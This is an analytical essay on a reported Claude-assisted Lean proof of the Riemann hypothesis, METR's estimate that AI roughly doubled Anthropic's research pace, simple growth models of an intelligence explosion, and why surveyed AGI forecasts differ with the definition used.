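The proof took about six weeks. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces it back to an argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found where to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, and says his description of those parts paraphrases a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

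Nobody else can confirm that division of labour from the code, and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that his announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company declined to comment. Alpöge says a cynical reading of the timing is false. These interests are a reason to be cautious about how much Claude did, but they don't affect the proof, which outsiders have checked.

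On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics whose version experts had already examined.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
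4. Several proof checkers accept every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Here one computer program is checking another, but the two work very differently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker, the kernel, is a small program that applies fixed logical rules, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which makes a shared bug unlikely. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running his own checks of all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's computers. He found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks also confirmed the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

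The proof's standing has improved since then, though mathematicians still don't fully understand it. On the first day, James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check a day later. A readable account is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with help from three companies' AI systems, but as of 22 November it still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove.

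International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a full human-readable proof by December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, and its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Those rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, so a delay is weak evidence of whether the proof is right.

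Mathematicians disagree about what kind of achievement this is. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) replies that this view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He at first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book containing a proof off a library shelf, but accepted a reader's objection that this gave Alpöge too little credit. He admitted that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement, and he asks how much of it came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

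### Whether the proof breaks the ceiling

Early reviewers say that the proof draws on a wide range of modern number theory, so someone who thinks models level off near human ability could say that it only recombines what people already knew. But no person had put those pieces together in 167 years, and that view gave no reason to expect a model to help do so. The proof also came sooner than forecasters expected. thezvi reports that forecasts on Metaculus had put a proof around 2035, and that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement.

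Whether Claude could have done it alone is less clear. The August attempt failed and the autumn attempt, which Alpöge directed, succeeded, which suggests that his direction mattered. But the model may also have improved in between, so we can't tell from the two attempts how much each contributed. The cautious conclusion is that a person and a model together went beyond what any person had managed, and that some of the decisive steps came from the model.

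Other November results need to be assessed individually. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted by VentureBeat, the match between its formal statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". The proof could therefore be logically valid but prove something slightly different from the conjecture. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had vetted Mathlib's statement beforehand.

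Even with these reservations, the claim that human ability limits everything generative models can do is no longer tenable. The solution to Erdős's 60-year-old problem would be enough on its own to refute it.

### Errors, eyesight and the physical world

Yann LeCun still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that errors accumulate over the words of an answer, as they do over the parts of a large project, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

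The Riemann proof is strong evidence against applying LeCun's argument to work that can be checked. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. The argument fails here because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. It is a better guide to work where nothing catches the mistakes.

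His other main argument has held up better, and no theorem bears on it. He says that text conveys little about the physical world, and has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have through text. His comparison with teenage learner drivers, which is about how efficiently people learn, also still stands. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities, but they rely on specialised systems and work in limited areas.

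Reinforcement learning is also slow for physical tasks. A robot that needs a minute for each attempt would take almost two years of nonstop work to make a million attempts, whereas a data centre can run a million attempts at a short mathematics problem in parallel. Simulation speeds up training, but a robot that succeeds in simulation can fail when real objects slip or bend differently. Cheaper robots or better simulations could reduce this practical obstacle.

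### Learning on the job

The Week reports that Nick Bostrom compares current AI to a recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because it cannot keep learning. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories supports his comparison, as does Epoch's finding that no leading model met its standard for an employee.

The Riemann project suggests a way around the problem in some fields. Once Lean had accepted an intermediate result, the model could use it in any later session without learning why it was true, so progress could build up over six weeks even if the model's parameters never changed. Alpöge was also involved throughout and could remember the plan. Most jobs don't produce such complete records. A note that a client dislikes surprises, for example, conveys much less than a year of working with that client. Bostrom's objection therefore has less force in mathematics than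 in work that depends on experience nobody has written down.

### When nobody can write the checker

Good prose is hard to reward automatically because no program can reliably recognise it. In late November, thezvi wrote that AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who tried to get models to write detective fiction and found that they did better when asked to predict how an existing story continued than when asked to write. If she is right, models write better fiction when they imitate people than when asked to write well, and human writing may still be close to the limit of what they can achieve in this kind of work. However, the evidence is thin because it consists of individual impressions without a blind comparison, and Dan Hendrycks considers Google's newest model, Gemini Neon, great at writing.

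METR's finding that models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did supports the same conclusion, as does the code behind the Riemann proof. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in a post that Business Standard quotes. The checker confirmed that the code was correct, but nothing tested whether a mathematician could learn from it, and at first nobody could. Anthropic's staff and Claude cut the code's length by more than 99% within five days, but a program can also measure length.

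thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. The first part is plausible, given the record in mathematics. It would still leave out fiction, dealings with clients and much physical work, so a system can be superhuman at proving theorems without being human-level in general. Yudkowsky's second claim depends on how much of AI research a program can check, since a faster training run is easy to measure but a good choice of what to study next is not.

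## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI seems to be speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the difference to AI. This faster pace would amount to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, as Good assumed it would.

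### When growth feeds on itself

Let A stand for the ability of AI systems that do the research needed to improve them. A simple model of their progress is

dA/dt = c·A<sup>p</sup>

where dA/dt is the rate of improvement, c sets the initial speed, and p describes how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. The table starts from A = 1, with c = 1 per year.

| p | Time each doubling takes | Outcome |
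|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the one before | Percentage growth slows; A reaches 36 after ten years |
| 1 | The same as the one before | Exponential growth; A reaches about 22,000 after ten years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | A becomes infinite after two years |
| 2 | Half as long | A becomes infinite after one year |

If p is above 1 and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after 1/(c(p − 1)) years, which is ten years when p = 1.1 and c = 1. No real technology becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must stop holding before then. In practice, a p above 1 means that progress speeds up until something it needs runs short.

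The value of p depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose that doubling the effort R multiplies the speed of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of A divides the percentage growth from a given effort by 2<sup>β</sup>. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c·R<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>−β</sup>

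While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do the research and R rises in proportion to A, the equation reduces to the first one, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2 and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 0.8 instead, p is 0.8 and percentage growth slows, even though AI does all the research.

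Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up its own development. Researchers often learn whether an idea works only by training a model with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for a week, however capable the researchers are. If a project spends half its time waiting for such runs, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. This limit isn't fixed, because better software can reduce the computing power that experiments need, and better researchers can choose more informative experiments. But a company that needs more chips has to wait for somebody to manufacture them and build a data centre with enough electricity.

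### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence on this question until autumn 2026, because AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team focused on whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

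METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces a summary of the data it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of efficiency gains in the two main stages of training, learning from text and reinforcement learning
- the computing power that Anthropic used for training in each area
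- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about their usefulness

The clearest public result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

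Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's interval because it also allows for doubts about the index and for the other evidence. Most METR staff on the project accepted the estimate, but some disagreed. METR had previously thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

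METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have mattered, because Anthropic could have gained a lot from using more of it every year even if the yearly increase never got larger. A shortage of chips could still slow progress.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but called that share substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. The rate without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2, so that help would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The total effect of AI could be somewhat larger, since Anthropic's researchers already used it in the earlier period. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration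 began.

People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". This fits Clark's description of a feedback loop with people in it, but it is not full recursive self-improvement.

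METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it learned more, and it said it wasn't confident in its current one. Even if that view is right, a year without an obstacle doesn't establish that p is above 1, because progress could continue at twice the old rate without speeding up any further.

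### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and several intermediate measures among the missing material. Readers therefore can't check how METR got from the data to its estimate of AI's share.

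thezvi takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. It may be, since METR said the missing evidence had informed its conclusions most. But METR also wrote that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a reason to put less weight on the conclusions, because outsiders might have interpreted the same data differently.

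The published index result also depends on how the calculation is done:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty within one method. Across the methods METR tried, the estimate falls as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case comparing them with other companies' models understates Anthropic's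 progress.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that the public cannot use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the lower figure appeared in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR added newer results, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October. Someone with access only to the released models would have had much weaker evidence of continuing acceleration.

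A single jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and a company then releases a much larger type of model that adds 14 points at once. The index gains 29 points that year but goes back to gaining 15 the next. Anthropic introduced such a larger type, Mythos, in 2026. dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. This suggests that part of the 1.9 may be a one-off gain, though the exercise is informal and dprkay agrees that METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in the rate.

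The index's units are arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, and a line that steepens on this scale might be straight on another. The choice of benchmarks can also make progress appear to accelerate. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If developers have shifted their effort towards them, the index will have sped up more than ability in general. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have increased again recently.

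For the same reasons, nobody can work out p from METR's figure. Suppose that equal steps on the index represent equal multiples of A, and that A doubled three times while its percentage growth rate doubled. The growth rate is c·A<sup>p − 1</sup>, so 8<sup>p − 1</sup> = 2, which gives p = 1.33. Each doubling would then take about 21% less time than the one before, and in the model A would become infinite in a finite time. But the same two growth rates would appear with p = 1 if a company adopted AI coding tools once and A then grew steadily at the higher rate. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to see the rate rise again without a matching rise in staff or computing power.

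### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's public statements before November described a smaller effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an August risk report in which the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

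The 1.97 figure is technically less than 2, but the public wording made the gap sound larger than it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, Anthropic still said it had found no sustained doubling. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which had data up to the end of October, because a company can reasonably want several months of fast growth before calling it sustained.

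The number matters because Anthropic has tied some of its safety commitments to the pace of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that, from her reading of the new report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

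Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees that policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy.

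His second reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to a competitor. But it can't justify every omission, because Anthropic both benefits from secrecy and decided what to withhold. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic has conflicting financial interests. Fast progress would appeal to investors as it prepares to sell shares, but admitting that it had crossed a threshold could bring costly obligations.

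### How twelvefold productivity can produce a doubling

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect than METR did. In informal polls on Slack and in interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

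The two results are compatible if AI speeds up only some of the work. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI speeds up work that took 55% of a project's time (s = 0.55) by a factor of 12 (k = 12), that work shrinks to about 4.6% of the original project time, while the other 45% takes as long as before. The project takes about half as long, so the overall speedup, S, is about 2. Even if the AI did its part instantly, S would rise only to 2.2.

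| Share of the work done 12 times as fast | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 99% | 10.8 times |

On this explanation, the parts of development that AI can't yet speed up limit the overall pace, and each one that developers automate makes a bigger difference than the last. Going from 90% to 99% automation nearly doubles the speed again.

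Diminishing returns offer a different explanation. If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.28, a twelvefold increase in effort across all the work would also double the speed, since 12<sup>0.28</sup> is about 2. But a hundredfold increase would raise the speed only 3.6 times. Both explanations fit the same two numbers, but under the first, full automation would remove the bottleneck and greatly accelerate progress, while under the second it would accelerate progress only modestly.

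The staff's figure may also be wrong. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

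### What developers believed and what the clock showed

METR had tested such beliefs in a randomised trial in early 2025, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

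The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial doesn't show that today's AI slows programmers down. The sample was small, the programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the models are long out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated the change in working time with late-2025 tools:

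| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited programmers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the AI of late 2025 probably did speed programmers up. The follow-up may understate the gain, because programmers who depend heavily on AI have good reason to avoid an experiment that forbids it on some tasks. Those who do take part can also leave out the tasks on which AI would help most. These problems make this kind of trial harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

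The trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current productivity. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, the programmers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long as usual when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Anthropic staff's 12 by the same factor gives 8, which is still far more than 2, so errors of that size would explain only a small part of the gap. But people could make larger errors about today's much more capable agents, particularly when they compare their work with how they imagine working without AI.

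In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the trial in mind. The survey and the trial could differ without either being wrong, because respondents estimated value and the trial measured time. Someone who uses AI to add useful tests to a program, for example, may take longer but produce something more valuable.

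### Counting code and delegated work

Companies also publish figures on code output, which don't depend on anyone's impression of speed. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (added to the shared version the company uses) in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

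He argues that people would not write eight times as much code if it were of little use to their research. Suppose research required coding and other work in fixed proportions, and other work took half of a researcher's time before AI. Useful code could then at most double, because even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work, for example when researchers write a quick program to test an idea they would once have analysed by hand. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

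This conclusion depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code today is as useful as one from before 2025. AI often writes far more code than necessary, as it did in the first version of the Riemann proof. If the average line at Anthropic were a quarter as useful as before, an eightfold rise in code would be a twofold rise in useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

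Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure something closer to research. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much it contributes to progress. If Claude leads the routine quarter of a project, the project may depend as much as before on the people who lead the rest.

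OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for a more independent AI researcher by March 2028. By its own account, then, OpenAI has automated some AI research tasks but not the whole research process.

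### Evidence beyond Anthropic

Public data show one clear acceleration, around April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after that date than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If progress were hyperbolic, as the growth equation predicts when p is above 1, the rate should have kept rising, but it has been nearly constant since that one increase.

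The earlier acceleration is more likely to have come from a new training method than from research done by AI, because models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024, when AI could do little research by itself. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double with little help from a feedback loop. METR's comparison excludes this change because its earlier period starts in March 2024, but a human discovery could also have produced part of the new acceleration.

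Epoch's public trend doesn't refute METR's finding. Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR studied one company's models, including unreleased ones. If Anthropic was behind its competitors when it sped up, the industry's best score could keep rising at the same rate until Anthropic took the lead. Similar growth across several companies would be much stronger evidence of a general feedback loop.

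Averages can also make revenue growth appear to accelerate when no company is growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, and would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

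Naam doubts that benchmark trends are a good guide to real research. He finds that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts implied. His critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality, so it can't directly contradict METR's estimate. But it does support METR's own reservation that progress on an index of well-specified tasks could speed up while performance on unclear requests, with missing information and unreliable tools, improves slowly.

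Two case studies in July tested more directly whether AI can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects meant for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had led the original projects rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. Still, the results are consistent with what Anthropic staff told METR about AI working mainly as an assistant.

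In METR's own later tests, its staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests the same weakness. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to improve by reinforcement learning. A lab may need months to learn whether a direction was good.

### The people AI has to match

An intelligence explosion depends on how AI compares with AI researchers, because they do the work that has to speed up. A system could beat the average worker in every office job and still have little effect on its own development if it were poor at choosing experiments. High scores on GDPval or the bar exam are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development. Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are weak evidence too, because a system needs no skill outside AI research to start an explosion.

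Even "matches AI researchers" doesn't specify which researchers. A large lab employs many people who can write training code well, but the choice of what to train, and how, may depend on a few of them. If AI equalled the median researcher, a company could run many copies and greatly increase its research effort. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort would make progress ten times as fast, if the company had enough computing power for the experiments. But if the median researcher's work can't replace the judgement of the best researchers, the copies would mostly produce more results for a few people to assess.

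But AI can speed up research without matching the best researchers, by taking over their coding, running their tests and letting them try more ideas. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report in May for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it, and METR estimates that this has since happened at Anthropic. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much of the remaining work AI can take over, such as deciding which ideas are worth a large training run.

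## How far do forecasts depend on the definition of human level?

Forecasts of human-level AI made since the end of 2024 range from 2027 to 2098. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they were answering different questions. In one series of surveys, asking about every occupation instead of every task produced dates 56 to 105 years later.

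### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, whose 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Most estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group instead estimated the date of full automation of labour, "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counted as fully automatable once people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

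*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which was the largest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, whose answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows the year the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
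|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the forecasts put it later. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people also does every task in every job. Full automation could come earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any job. Different people answered the two questions, so the result doesn't show that any respondent contradicted themselves.

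One explanation is that naming an occupation brings to mind everything a worker does, including the parts nobody would list, whereas "every task" may suggest a long series of tests. The 2016 respondents' forecasts for their own profession fit this explanation. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. Those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and about 124 years. AI research also consists of tasks, so its automation should not come later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents may instead see more obstacles in work they know well, or may be reluctant to imagine a machine doing it.

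Another possibility is that a question about jobs leads people to think about when employers would actually use the machines. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by telling respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but some may have allowed for delays by hospitals and regulators anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. If he is roughly right, confusion about adoption would explain about ten years of a 56-year gap.

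Forecasts depend even on how respondents are asked for a date. In the 2016 survey, some gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed period, such as 25 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but Grace and colleagues found that the choice of form affected every forecast. They averaged the results because they had no good reason to prefer either form.

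According to Portfolio, the latest survey's researchers still don't know why the gap between tasks and occupations is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the two sets of answers, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Pooling would at least stop readers from quoting the earlier date as the profession's view. But the pooled date would average two answers that can't both be right, so it would still be a poor guide to when either condition will hold.

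The 2042 date is also less reliable because of who answered and when. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The respondents answered two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about one hour, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. They hadn't seen GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or METR's findings at Anthropic. The 2023 round gave a date 12 years earlier than the 2022 round, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two. A survey today would therefore probably give a date before 2042, though it's unclear how much earlier.

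### What current forecasters are predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

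Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Without that condition, the date would be later. The dates are also estimates of when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expected the technology in 2035 and then five years of argument about it should have answered 2040.

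Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two AGI questions that depend on specific tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test
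- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score 90% on difficult programming problems, average 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and have a robot assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Leading models already exceed 90% on MMLU, so the date probably depends mainly on the robot test, which a system could fail even if it could automate all office work.

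A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 used a much looser standard, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The poll is small, but it shows how much an easier definition can change forecasts. People can also accept a loose definition and still doubt the technology, since 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

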